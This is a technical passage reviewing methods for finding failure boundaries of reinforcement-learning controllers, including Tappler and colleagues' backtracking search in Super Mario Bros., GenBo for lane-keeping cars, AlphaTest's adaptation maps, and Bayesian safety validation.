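To test a controller, Tappler and colleagues replay the actions of the reference trace up to a chosen state and then let the controller take over for a fixed number of steps. The controller fails if it reaches an unsafe state within those steps. They run each test several times, and the result is the share of runs that fail.

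The three test suites differ in where the controller takes over. In the simple suite, it takes over at each boundary state. The interval suite adds the states up to a set number of steps before or after each boundary state on the reference trace. The action-coverage suite goes back *k* steps from each boundary state and tries every possible sequence of *k* actions before the controller takes over. With five actions and *k* = 3, this gives 125 tests per boundary state.

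The learned controller in the braking example needs 7.3 m to stop. It crashes if it takes over at 6.5 m, so the simple suite shows that it can fail but not the distance at which it starts to fail. An interval of two steps adds a crash at 7.2 m and a pass at 7.9 m, which bracket the 7.3 m stopping distance.

A failure in the simple or interval suite is normally valid, because the reference trace shows that success was possible from that state. The action-coverage suite can include tests that are impossible to pass, because it discards a test only if the replayed actions consistently end the episode. The actions can also leave the controller in a state where failure is unavoidable but hasn't happened yet, such as in mid-air above a pit with no way to reach the other side. The suite then counts that failure against the controller.

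### Super Mario Bros.

Tappler and colleagues tested three controllers for Super Mario Bros., a video game in which the player runs to the right, jumps over gaps and avoids enemies. The controllers had learned from screen images by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. They earned up to 5 points per step for moving right and lost 25 for dying. One could only run fast and jump to the right. A second, called "basic", could also run slowly in both directions. The third, "right-complex", could not run left but could press up and down, which gave it the most actions. Each had trained for 80,000 episodes on the first level.

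In the simple suite, the two-move controller failed 10% of the time and right-complex about 38%. All three suites found failures in every controller. These rates are useful for comparing controllers and finding weak places, but they are not the probability of dying in an ordinary game, because every test starts at a dangerous moment on a route that the search chose. Right-complex had the least trouble at the early boundary states, which it had explored most during training. The interval suite also exposed failures near the third and fourth boundary states that the simple suite had missed.

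On the second level, separately trained controllers did considerably worse. The two-move controller was again the safest, but even it failed almost every time at several boundary states.

Total reward was an imperfect guide to safety. Its correlation with the failure rate was −0.7 across all controllers, training stages and suites. Tappler and colleagues also tried rewarding progress less often, so that the penalty for dying would weigh more. After 20,000 episodes, this made the controllers less safe in all but one comparison. However, right-complex trained this way was safe at the twelfth boundary state, where the version with ordinary rewards had failed. The boundary state itself did not change, because it is a property of the level.

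Ten runs per test can miss rare failures. At one boundary state, the controller failed in the simple suite but not in a larger suite that included the same test. A controller that fails 5% of the time from a given state has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs.

### What one reference run can miss

In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) present STARLA, a rival method that searches for whole episodes in which the controller fails. They object that the backtracking method needs a reference trace that both solves the task and leads past every kind of danger. Such a trace may be hard to find, and one that only solves the task may miss some classes of danger. For example, a route along the upper platforms of a level produces no tests of the gaps and enemies below.

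In this case, finding a trace took a few minutes on a laptop, compared with several days of training on a cluster. For harder tasks, Tappler and colleagues suggest using human demonstrations as a starting point for generating further traces. But a successful demonstration contains no failed attempts, so a tester would still have to try other actions along it to find the boundary states.

The objection about missed dangers is harder to answer. Tappler and colleagues generate more varied runs by fuzzing, which means repeatedly changing and recombining the reference trace, and these runs take the controller to many other parts of the level. But they use these runs to compare rewards, and take the boundary states for the safety tests from the reference trace alone. Running the backtracking search along many varied routes would miss fewer dangers. Without that, a good result in the safety suites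 is little evidence that the controller is safe away from the reference route.

Zolfagharian and colleagues also point out that the search needs more computation as the number of actions grows, since it has to try each one repeatedly. With five actions and 22 repetitions of each, it needs 110 trials in a single state. In Super Mario Bros., the search used only the simplest controller's two moves, which are enough to complete most levels. A driving task has no short list of actions to try, because a steering angle can take any value in a range.

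Their remaining objection is that the method works only for controllers that choose actions at random. This is hard to reconcile with the original definitions, which describe a policy as a fixed choice of action for each state. A better argument for the objection may be that a controller that always makes the same choices might never enter the states on another player's route, and a failure from a state it never reaches is weaker evidence against it. Zolfagharian and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting only episodes that are consistent with the controller's own choices. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a robotics benchmark, does so by restoring states recorded during a robot policy's own failed runs.

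### GenBo: starting the car in the middle of a lap

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for the states in which a particular neural network controller starts to fail. They judged that backtracking search would not scale to driving and developed GenBo instead. GenBo takes a closed track that the car completes without error, changes the car's position, speed and heading on the track, and lets the controller drive from there.

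In GenBo, a state is recoverable if the car stays in its lane for at least 12.5 seconds after starting from it. A boundary pair consists of one recoverable and one non-recoverable state that are at most 40 cm, 3 km/h and 7.2° apart. GenBo also excludes trivially difficult starts by requiring the car's centre to be inside the 4 m lane, its speed to be at most 30 km/h and its heading to be within 20° of the road's direction.

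The search begins with a state from a run by an autopilot, a conventional controller that knows the exact positions of the car and the track and drives along the middle of the lane. GenBo copies this state and makes the copy slightly harder by moving the car away from the centre, speeding it up or turning it further from the road's direction. If the network recovers from both states, GenBo creates a list of up to three increasingly difficult versions of the pair and simulates only the last. There are then three possibilities:

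- The car recovers from one of the two states, so this is a boundary pair.
- It recovers from both, so GenBo extends the list with harder pairs.
- It recovers from neither, so GenBo bisects the list to look for a pair with different verdicts.

One search uses 40 starting states and allows ten evaluations for each, not counting repeated runs. In one pair for the best network, the two states have the same position and heading, but the network recovers at about 24 km/h and loses control at about 27 km/h.

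The bisection works best if each change makes driving harder. Biagiola and Tonella used a trend test and found that the car's largest deviation from the centre of the lane generally grows along the list. Where it does not, GenBo can still find a boundary pair, but perhaps not the most difficult one.

Unlike DeepJanus, GenBo also repeats its tests. It runs each candidate pair three more times and keeps the pair if the verdicts differ at least twice. After the search, it runs every remaining pair ten times, and the analysis includes any pair whose verdicts differ at least once. This last rule is lenient, and a pair could satisfy both rules by chance alone if the car recovers from each state half the time.

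### Four stages of training

Biagiola and Tonella tested Dave-2, a widely used lane-keeping model, in the Donkey Car simulator. They trained it on about 5,000 images of the autopilot's driving and saved four versions at different stages of training, each of which could already drive two laps of the training track from a normal start. They ran nine searches for each version and nine for the autopilot.

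| Controller | Boundary pairs per search | Radius | Recovery from the others' boundary states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 10.7 | 0.63 | 16% |
| Stage 2 | 7.8 | 0.72 | 55% |
| Stage 3 | 4.8 | 0.75 | 72% |
| Stage 4 | 5.9 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Autopilot | 1.3 | 0.75 | 99% |

For the last column, each controller started from the boundary states of all the others. The stage 2 network recovered in 96% of runs from states where stage 1 had failed, while stage 1 recovered in only 20% of runs from states where stage 2 had failed. The two networks would have scored the same on an ordinary test on the training track. The DeepJanus experiment included no such comparison between controllers. Here, the networks could also be ranked by their error on held-out images. Stage 4 ranked above stage 3 on that measure, but it drove no better from boundary states.

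The radius is less informative. It measures how far the failing states are from a car standing still in the middle of its lane, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is averaged over the boundary pairs found, so it doesn't reflect how many there are. The radius separates stage 1 from the rest, but it is the same for the autopilot and stage 3, although the autopilot has far fewer boundary pairs.

### Retraining and the two published gains

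Biagiola and Tonella then placed the autopilot in the failing state of each boundary pair and recorded five seconds of its driving, leaving out cases where the autopilot also left the lane. They added the recorded images to the original training data, retrained the stage 3 and stage 4 networks from scratch, and tested them on eight new tracks. A run counted as a success if the car stayed in its lane for 30 seconds. The table shows success rates before and after retraining, averaged over nine retrained versions of each network.

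| Track | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (mirror image of the training track) | 16% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| 3 | 0% → 0% | 56% → 72% |
| 4 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 5 | 21% → 87% | 70% → 93% |
| 6 | 0% → 20% | 1% → 16% |
| 7 | 33% → 81% | 23% → 78% |
| 8 | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 1% |
| 9 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Average | 8.8% → 32.8% | 18.8% → 32.5% |

The average success rate rose 3.7-fold for stage 3 and 1.7-fold for stage 4. Both networks finished at about 33%, so stage 3 improved by a larger multiple because it started lower. Both kept their 100% success rate on the training track.

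The abstracts of the two published versions give different gains. For the earlier version, Biagiola and Tonella retrained only the stage 4 network, and the abstract reports a success rate up to 16 times higher. That figure comes from track 6 alone, where the rate rose from 1% to 16%, while the average gain was 1.7-fold. For the final version they added the stage 3 network, and the abstract gives an average gain of up to 3 times, apparently rounded down from 3.7. The text still mentions 16 as the maximum for a single track. The averages are the better summary because a ratio with a base of 1% exaggerates a small change. The stage 4 network improved far more on track 7, by 55 percentage points, but the ratio there is only 3.4.

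It is less clear whether the gain came from using boundary states. The original training images showed only an autopilot driving along the middle of the lane, so the network had hardly any examples of returning to it. Images of recovery from any off-centre state might have helped. Biagiola and Tonella compared GenBo with a simpler evolutionary search. Retraining on pairs from that search raised the averages to 22.8% and 19.5%, but these gains were not statistically significant. However, the search found about one pair per run for each of these networks, compared with about five for GenBo, so it supplied much less new training data. Retraining on an equal number of randomly chosen valid states would be a fairer control.

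Searches that aren't designed to locate a boundary can also produce useful training data. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) retrained controllers on ordinary crashes found by several search methods. Most of the methods made the controllers more robust, and those designed to find varied crashes helped most.

### The task's boundary and the controller's boundary

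The braking car has no room for error at 6.3 m, whichever controller drives it, and the learned controller starts to fail at 7.3 m. Tappler and colleagues search for the first kind of boundary, and GenBo searches for the second. Retraining can reduce the 7.3 m, but only a change to the task itself, such as better brakes or a lower speed, can reduce the 6.3 m. A tester can therefore reuse the boundary states of a game level for every controller that plays it, but has to rerun GenBo's search after each round of training.

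To measure the difference between the two boundaries, a tester has to know which failures were avoidable. A single success from a state proves that the state isn't bad, but a tester who sees only failures, however many, can't conclude that it is bad, because an untried controller might have succeeded.

In GenBo's experiment, the autopilot started from the states where the networks had failed and recovered in 99% to 100% of runs for the first three stages and 89% for stage 4. Nearly all of these failures were therefore due to the networks and not to the car or the track. In the other 11% of stage 4 runs, recovery may have been impossible, or the autopilot may have been too weak. The autopilot did have some weaknesses, since the stage 3 network recovered in 18% of runs from states where the autopilot had failed, although this figure is based on only about a dozen pairs.

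The backtracking search has the same problem in reverse. It treats a state as bad once all its attempts from there have failed, and in Super Mario Bros. those attempts used only two moves. A controller that can slow down or turn back might escape from some of those states. The search therefore finds the boundary for play with those two moves, which may be stricter than the boundary for the other controllers.

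Kang and colleagues count a crash against a controller only if a second, independently trained and highly robust policy passes the same test. This rule excludes impossible tests, but it also excludes avoidable crashes when the second policy also fails, so the count is a lower bound on the number of avoidable crashes.

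## AlphaTest: how far an environment can change before a reinforcement learning agent fails to adapt

In the GenBo experiments, researchers retrained the controller and then tested it again. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, often called an agent, could in principle keep learning on its own after release, because it needs only rewards and no labelled data. If a floor becomes slippery or a joint wears out, an early failure may matter less than whether the agent can learn to cope. In *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2022) ask how far the environment can change before the agent can no longer adapt.

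AlphaTest treats a whole environment as one scenario. The controller trains further in the changed environment before it is judged to have passed or failed. The boundary between changes the controller can adapt to and those it cannot is called the adaptation frontier. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) describes a later tool that looks for weaknesses in the controller without training it further.

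### A heavier cart and a heavier pole

CartPole is a simulated task in which a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force at every step. The controller earns one point per step until the pole leans more than 15°, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre or 500 steps have passed. It has solved the task if it averages at least 475 points over 100 episodes. Biagiola and Tonella accept a 20% loss after the environment changes, so a controller has adapted if it averages at least 380 points. They also test whether it can still do the original task, where they accept a loss of only about 5% and set the threshold at 450.

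The worked example, with invented results, varies the mass of the cart from 1 to 10 and the mass of the pole from 0.1 to 4, limits chosen by the tester. AlphaTest first doubles one parameter at a time, or halves it if smaller values are harder, until the controller scores below 380 points without any new training. Suppose this happens at a cart mass of 2 and, separately, at a pole mass of 0.4. These are 2 and 4 times the original values, so AlphaTest uses those multipliers repeatedly up to the limits. This gives cart masses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 and pole masses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 4, which combine to make 20 environments, including the original.

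The exponential search is named for this spacing. It picks environments from the other 19, for example at random, and trains the controller in each until it finds one where adaptation fails. Training results vary with the random seed, so AlphaTest trains three copies and counts the adaptation as successful if at least two reach 380 points. In the example, all three copies adapt to a cart of mass 4 with a pole of mass 1.6, and none adapts to a cart of mass 10 with a pole of mass 4.

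A binary search then narrows the gap between the failed environment and the original one. It works like the bisection of the braking distance, except that each step halves the difference in only one parameter, chosen at random. The distance between two environments *a* and *b* with *n* parameters is their average relative difference:

distance = (1/*n*) · Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*| / ((|*aᵢ*| + |*bᵢ*|)/2)

The search starts from the pair (1, 0.1) and (10, 4), where the first number is the mass of the cart.

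| Environment tested | Copies that adapt | Remaining pair | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5.5, 4) | 1 of 3 | (1, 0.1) and (5.5, 4) | 1.64 |
| (5.5, 2.05) | 2 of 3 | (5.5, 2.05) and (5.5, 4) | 0.32 |

In the last row, the two environments differ only in the mass of the pole, by 1.95. Dividing this by the mean of 3.025 gives 0.64, and averaging that with the cart's difference of zero gives 0.32. The search stops here because 0.32 is below the example's generous threshold of 0.5. With the threshold of 0.05 that Biagiola and Tonella suggest for a small change, the search would have to halve the difference three or four more times. AlphaTest then returns to the remaining environments and repeats both searches until it has dealt with all 19.

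Two environments at a distance of 0.05 can still differ by 10% in one of two parameters, or by 20% in one of four, because the formula averages over all parameters. The formula also can't measure the size of a change from zero, since the relative difference between zero and any positive number is 2. Doubling doesn't work either, because twice zero is still zero. A parameter such as cart friction, which is zero in the original task, therefore needs special treatment.

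### The cost of one verdict

Determining whether a controller can adapt to a changed environment takes up to three training sessions, each up to half as long as the original training, whereas determining whether it passes a braking scenario takes one simulated run. AlphaTest interrupts each session at regular intervals to test the controller over 20 episodes, and ends the session as soon as the controller passes.

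In CartPole, this took about four minutes per environment for one of the algorithms tested, although the original training took only two. DeepJanus needed at least 1,200 new verdicts for one search on roads. At four minutes each, that many verdicts would take more than three days in CartPole, one of the simplest tasks in reinforcement learning. Biagiola and Tonella therefore use methods that halve the remaining range at each step instead of evolutionary search.

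AlphaTest also saves time by inferring many verdicts instead of training the controller to get each one. If the controller has adapted to masses of 4 and 1.6, AlphaTest assumes that it can also adapt to 2 and 0.4, where both the cart and the pole are lighter. If it has failed at 5.5 and 4, AlphaTest assumes that it would also fail at 8 and 4. This rule, called dominance analysis, supplied 43% to 95% of the verdicts in the experiments. Getting those verdicts by training would have increased the search time by about 250% on average.

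As a baseline, the researchers picked environments at random and tested the close neighbours of each. Although this method used slightly more points than AlphaTest, it found significantly fewer boundary pairs in 11 of 12 comparisons. In one CartPole comparison, it found 0.8 pairs per search and AlphaTest found 5.6. However, AlphaTest can infer whether the controller passes or fails in either environment of a pair, so some of its pairs may be partly predictions. A tester who wants to rely on a particular pair should first train the controller in both environments.

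### From search points to two maps

To turn the search points into a map, AlphaTest divides the range of each parameter into 100 steps, which gives 10,000 cells for two parameters. Each cell that contains a search point receives the share of copies that adapted there. An empty cell next to filled ones takes the mean of its filled neighbours. For example, neighbours with 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.45, which is just on the failing side. AlphaTest repeats this until it has filled every cell.

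The adaptation volume is the share of cells with a value above 0.5. For two parameters, AlphaTest also draws a heatmap from green (successful adaptation) to red (failure), with extra smoothing to make the boundary easier to see. For three or more parameters, it projects the boundary pairs onto a plane, groups nearby ones and fits a decision tree that describes each group by its parameter values.

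A second map shows where adapted controllers forget the original environment. For example, a controller that has learned to balance a heavy pole may no longer balance the original one. AlphaTest therefore returns every successfully adapted copy to the original environment and records a regression if the copy averages less than 450 points. The anti-regression volume is the share of the adapted area where at most half of the copies regress. Since each algorithm has its own adapted area, a high value may just mean that the algorithm adapted only to a few mild changes.

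### Results for DQN, PPO and SAC

Biagiola and Tonella compared three common algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the long-term reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly and limits the size of each update. SAC (soft actor-critic) combines the two approaches and also rewards variety in its actions.

The experiments covered CartPole and three other small simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the controller swings a pendulum up and keeps it there. In MountainCar, a weak car rocks back and forth until it has enough speed to climb a hill. In Acrobot, a two-link arm swings its tip up to a given height. The table shows the adaptation volume followed by the anti-regression volume, averaged over five searches.

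| Task and parameters varied | PPO | SAC | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (pole length, cart friction) | 29%, 95% | 12%, 86% | 27%, 76% |
| Pendulum (time step, length) | 3.0%, 80% | 5.0%, 85% | 1.4%, 88% |
| MountainCar (force, gravity) | 1.0%, 55% | 0.2%, 82% | 0.4%, 80% |
| Acrobot (length and centre of mass of first link) | 1.0%, 100% | 0.9%, 93% | 0.9%, 100% |

PPO has the largest adaptation volume in three of the four tasks, but two of these leads are tiny. In CartPole it leads DQN by two percentage points, while the standard deviation of PPO's volume across the five searches is about nine points. Biagiola and Tonella decline to call PPO better in general, partly because they tested so few tasks.

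The ranking also depends on the range of parameter values mapped. In the experiments, AlphaTest extended each parameter's range to four times the value at which a controller not trained for the change first failed (or to a quarter of it, if smaller values are harder). These limits differ between algorithms, so the table uses the narrowest range for all three. With each algorithm's own range, the CartPole volumes are 14% for PPO and 28% for DQN, which reverses their order. For the same reason, the volumes of 29% in CartPole and 1% in Acrobot do not show that CartPole controllers adapt better.

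A tester who knows which changes to expect can learn more from the heatmaps. None of the CartPole controllers adapted to a pole of length 4, eight times the original, but all of them adapted to the highest friction tested. With no friction, DQN adapted to lengths of up to about 2.3. Its green area is larger than PPO's in the published heatmaps, although PPO has the larger average volume. At moderate friction, however, PPO still adapted comfortably to changes at DQN's boundary. An engineer who expects both longer poles and more friction might therefore choose PPO.

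In MountainCar, PPO adapted to the widest range of changes but also forgot the original task most often. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that DQN and SAC forget less because, unlike PPO, they store experience from the original environment and keep learning from it. But PPO forgot the least in CartPole, so stored experience cannot be the whole explanation.

Adding parameters reduces the volumes quickly. For PPO in CartPole, the volume falls from 29% to 5% when the pole's mass also varies, and to 1.4% when the cart's mass varies as well. For four parameters, the researchers used 50 steps per parameter to save time, which still makes 6.25 million cells. AlphaTest filled these from an average of 655 search points for PPO.

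### Inferred verdicts and filled cells

Even with two parameters, most of the map is an estimate. The average PPO search in CartPole had 46 points, of which AlphaTest inferred 28, so training in 18 environments determined the colour of 10,000 cells. Doubling the number of steps per parameter changed the three CartPole volumes by at most 1.4%, but it added no new measurements. Training the controller in a random sample of the filled cells would test the map better.

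The inferred verdicts depend on the assumption that each parameter makes the task harder in only one direction. Biagiola and Tonella list this as a limitation and suggest running the tool twice for a parameter that makes the task harder in both directions. Running it twice doesn't help when two changes cancel out. Suppose a tester also varies the force of the push, and the controller fails to adapt either when the force doubles or when both masses double. AlphaTest would infer that it also fails when all three double. But without friction, the cart and pole would then move exactly as in the original task, which the controller already solves. Tests of driving autopilots have also shown that a controller can pass a hard case and fail an easier one.

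Dominance can also spread a chance result across the map. If each copy has a 40% chance of adapting to an environment, at least two of three will succeed 35% of the time. When that happens, AlphaTest marks every easier environment as a success without testing it. With five copies, a majority would still succeed 32% of the time.

In the experiments, using five copies instead of three made the adaptation volumes more stable and added 71% to the search time. The reported standard error fell by 48% on average, but this overstates the gain in stability. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of copies, so it would have fallen by 23% even if the standard deviation had not changed. The standard deviation itself fell by about a third.

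The map of forgetting is most reliable for the environments where the controller actually trained. When AlphaTest infers that the controller can adapt to an easier environment, it also copies the forgetting result from the harder one. However, Biagiola and Tonella find that this map is often discontinuous. For example, DQN forgot the original CartPole task after adapting to low friction and pole lengths between about 1.2 and 1.7, but not after adapting to many of the surrounding environments. Copying results or filling empty cells can hide a region like this or make it look larger than it is.

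AlphaTest needs parameters with ordered numerical values, so it can't map changes such as reversing an agent's observations or rewards. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested both of these changes. A2C, a standard algorithm, ended with a normalized score of only 0.33 after observations were reversed, but close to 1 after rewards were reversed.

### Time, learning method and the moment of the test

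A controller may fail to adapt only because it ran out of time. Biagiola and Tonella doubled the training time for the algorithm with the smallest adaptation volume in each task. The adaptation volumes grew by 23% to 47%, while the anti-regression volumes fell by 3% to 21%. The boundary in the original maps is therefore the limit of what the controller can learn in half its original training time.

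In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) also found that larger changes take longer to learn. Their controller needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from a simulator to a real model car, but only about 10,000 to adapt to socks on the car's rear wheels. They see no fundamental reason why their method could not adapt to any change, given enough time and a suitable learning algorithm. Two changes to one car are weak evidence for that view, and one of their simulated walking robots never recovered from a weakened leg.

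The learning method can matter as much as the learning time. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal and then suddenly changed its situation. Starting from the same trained network, they continued training with either PPO, which learns from batches of experience, or streaming methods, which update the network after every step. The table shows the highest success rate the best version of each reached during the new training, averaged over five runs.

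| Change | PPO | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| One leg stuck | 49% | 97% |
| Goals moved | 9% | 81% |
| Slippery floor | 4% | 42% |

Two controllers that are identical when the environment changes can have very different adaptation boundaries if their learning methods or settings differ. A tester therefore has to repeat the search for the boundary whenever the method or its settings change, even if the network stays the same.

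In the same study, a robot arm had to push a cube to a goal that had moved. With the best streaming method, its success rate rose to 78% and then fell to about 20% as training went on. AlphaTest stops training at the first successful test, so it could count such a controller as adapted and miss the later decline. It would be safer to train for the full time and require the controller to pass several tests in a row.

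Each AlphaTest session also starts from a copy of the original controller, so the map applies only to the first change after release. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained an agent on a repeating sequence of Atari games and found that the agent gradually lost its ability to learn. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) attributes the loss of performance in continuously changing environments mainly to instability. In either case, a controller that has already adapted several times may fail at a change that the original could handle.

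Two more tests would make the map easier to interpret. The first, which would be quick, is to run the original controller in each environment without further training. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) reports that standard algorithms already generalise well across variations of CartPole, so part of the green area may require no adaptation. The second is to train new controllers from scratch in the environments where adaptation failed. A success would show that the failure was avoidable, as with GenBo's autopilot. Some failures may be unavoidable, for example if the fixed force cannot move a very heavy cart fast enough to catch the pole.

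Biagiola and Tonella intend the map to help developers decide whether a controller can safely keep learning after release. Developers also need to know what happens while the controller adapts. The model car in Domberg and Schildbach's experiment drove jerkily and crashed after it left the simulator, and took about eight minutes to stabilise. An AlphaTest map would show such a change in green if the controller eventually passed, however many times it had crashed before.

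## Bayesian safety validation: estimating the whole failure region from few runs

AlphaTest fills the empty cells of its map with averages of their neighbours, so a cell far from any training session looks as reliable as a cell next to one. A surrogate model can avoid this by giving an uncertainty with each prediction, so the tester can see which parts of the map are based on nearby runs. Bayesian safety validation uses such a model to estimate the shape of the failure region and the probability that a system will fail in operation.

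### Predictions with a stated uncertainty

A common surrogate model for this purpose is the Gaussian process. It treats the margins of all scenarios as random quantities with a joint normal distribution, in which nearby scenarios have similar margins and distant ones are almost unrelated. Updating this distribution with the results of past runs gives a predicted margin and a variance for any other scenario *x*:

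predicted margin = **k** · *K*⁻¹ · **m**

variance = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k** · *K*⁻¹ · **k**

Here **m** lists the measured margins, *K* holds the covariance between each pair of runs, and **k** holds the covariance between *x* and each run. The tester chooses how covariance falls with distance. One standard choice is *s*² · exp(−distance/*ℓ*), where *s* is the typical size of a margin and *ℓ* sets how quickly the covariance falls.

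Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, describe a simple rule for choosing the next run, called Straddle. It picks the scenario with the highest

score = 1.96 · standard deviation − |predicted margin − threshold|

The threshold is zero if the margin decides the verdict. A positive score means zero lies inside the 95% interval around the prediction, so the verdict is still uncertain. Suppose the braking car has made two runs, with a margin of −1.3 m at a gap of 6 m and +2.7 m at 10 m. With *s* = 2 m and *ℓ* = 4 m, the model gives these values.

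| Gap (m) | Predicted margin (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | −0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 7 | −0.33 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| 7.5 | 0.14 | 1.32 | 2.44 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 1.36 | 2.04 |
| 9 | 1.61 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| 14 | 0.99 | 1.86 | 2.65 |

Between the two runs, the rule favours 7.5 m, close to the true boundary at 7.3 m. But if the scenario space extends to 14 m, the rule tests 14 m first because no run is nearby, whereas bisection would never leave its bracket.

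The standard deviation depends only on where the runs are and on the chosen covariance, not on the measured margins. If the car also fails between 8.6 m and 8.9 m and every run misses that range, the model will predict a pass there with low uncertainty. The stated uncertainty is therefore only as reliable as the covariance's assumption about how quickly the controller's behaviour can change.

Sudden jumps in the margin cause a related problem. If a network stops detecting an obstacle at some distance, the margin may drop from +1 m to −5 m without passing through zero. A smooth surrogate interpolates between the runs on either side of the jump and places the boundary about a sixth of the way from the passing run to the failing one, regardless of where the jump is. Betti and colleagues therefore recommend fitting a classifier to the pass/fail verdicts instead of a curve to the margins.

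### Abrupt changes in an underwater vehicle's missions

Mullins, Stankiewicz and Gupta (2017) published an early search of this kind in *Automated generation of diverse and challenging scenarios for test and evaluation*. A later dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018), gives the full method. It looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome of a mission. The Gaussian process version makes the next runs where this product is highest:

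value of a run = |gradient of the prediction|*ᵍ* · (standard deviation)*ᵛ*

The exponents *g* and *v* set the balance between steep places and unexplored ones. The rule needs no threshold, which helps when a mission can end in several ways. But like the program derivative, it finds only abrupt changes.

After the search, a clustering algorithm groups runs with similar scores into types of outcome. The method then pairs each run with the nearest run of a different type and keeps the pairs that are close enough. These boundary pairs can separate any two types of outcome, such as completing a mission and turning back early.

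Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so Mullins also tried a faster rule. It uses the spread of scores among the nearest runs instead of the gradient, and the average distance to those runs instead of the standard deviation. The table shows how many runs each search needed to converge when tested on artificial functions with known boundaries.

| Function | Evenly spread runs | Gaussian process | Nearest neighbours |
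|---|---|---|---|
| 2 parameters, hills and cliffs | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| 2 parameters, flat steps | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| 3 parameters, flat steps | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

The nearest-neighbour rule cut the number of runs by more than half where the boundaries were sharp, but by only an eighth on the function with hills. In a separate test, its advantage shrank quickly as the share of random stray verdicts rose to 10%, because each one looks like a boundary and attracts more runs.

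The main application was an unmanned underwater vehicle that had to survey several areas, surface to transmit data within a time window, and return without hitting anything. The vehicle's software was hand-written, not learned, but the search treats it as a black box and would work the same way on a learned controller. With 18 parameters and more than 800,000 valid runs per method, the adaptive search put at least 50% more samples than evenly spread runs did on all boundaries except the most common one, but its boundary pairs were only 4% to 8% closer together.

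In November 2017, the team ran five of the boundary pairs on a real vehicle at a US Navy test site. Two pairs behaved as the simulator had predicted. In another, the vehicle made the expected decision but followed a different route. In the remaining two, differences in speed and current put both scenarios on the same side of the boundary, and the team had to move them further apart to see the change in behavior. A pair that is very close in simulation can therefore easily fail to show the change in the field, because a small simulator error can shift the boundary past both scenarios.

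### Three rules for choosing runs

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) adds an operating model *p*(*x*) of how likely each scenario is in real use. A failure on an ordinary approach to a runway then matters more than one at an angle that no pilot would fly.

Their method needs only verdicts, coded as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. It moves these values slightly toward 0.5, converts them to log-odds, fits a Gaussian process and converts the predictions back. The result, *f*(*x*), lies between 0 and 1, and the predicted boundary is where it equals 0.5. For a system that always gives the same verdict in the same scenario, a value of 0.5 reflects the model's uncertainty about which verdict that is.

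Each iteration makes three runs, one for each rule:

- **Uncertainty:** choose the *x* with the largest σ(*x*) · *p*(*x*)^(1/*αt*), where σ is the standard deviation of the surrogate, *t* is the number of the iteration and *α* is a constant.
- **Boundary refinement:** choose the *x* with the largest [*f*(*x*) · (1 − *f*(*x*)) + 0.1 · σ(*x*)] · *p*(*x*)^(1/*αt*).
- **Likely failures:** draw *x* at random in proportion to *p*(*x*), but only from places where *f*(*x*) + 0.1 · σ(*x*) is at least 0.5.

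In the boundary rule, the product *f*(1 − *f*) is 0.25 on the predicted boundary and falls to 0.09 where *f* is 0.1 or 0.9. Adding the uncertainty to this product makes the rule favour parts of the boundary with few runs nearby.

The exponent 1/*αt* makes the search concentrate on likely scenarios first and widen later. With *α* = 1, a scenario that is a hundredth as likely as another has 0.01 times its weight in the first iteration, 0.63 times in the tenth and 0.95 times in the hundredth. The third rule applies the full weighting toward likely scenarios in every iteration, since those contribute most to the failure probability.

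### From the map to a probability

The direct way to estimate a failure probability is to draw scenarios from the operating model and count failures, but this takes many runs if failures are rare. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), the number of runs needed for an error of about 10% is roughly 100 divided by the failure probability, or 100,000 runs for a probability of one in a thousand.

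Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing scenarios from another distribution, *q*, that favours failures, and correcting for the bias with weights:

failure probability ≈ average of [*p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)] · verdict*ᵢ*

If a condition occurs once in a thousand landings but makes up half the tests, each failure under that condition counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The best possible *q* draws only failures, in proportion to their likelihood in use. Every weight then equals the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer, but constructing this *q* requires already knowing that probability. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, warn that a poorly chosen *q* can give a less precise estimate than plain sampling with the same number of runs.

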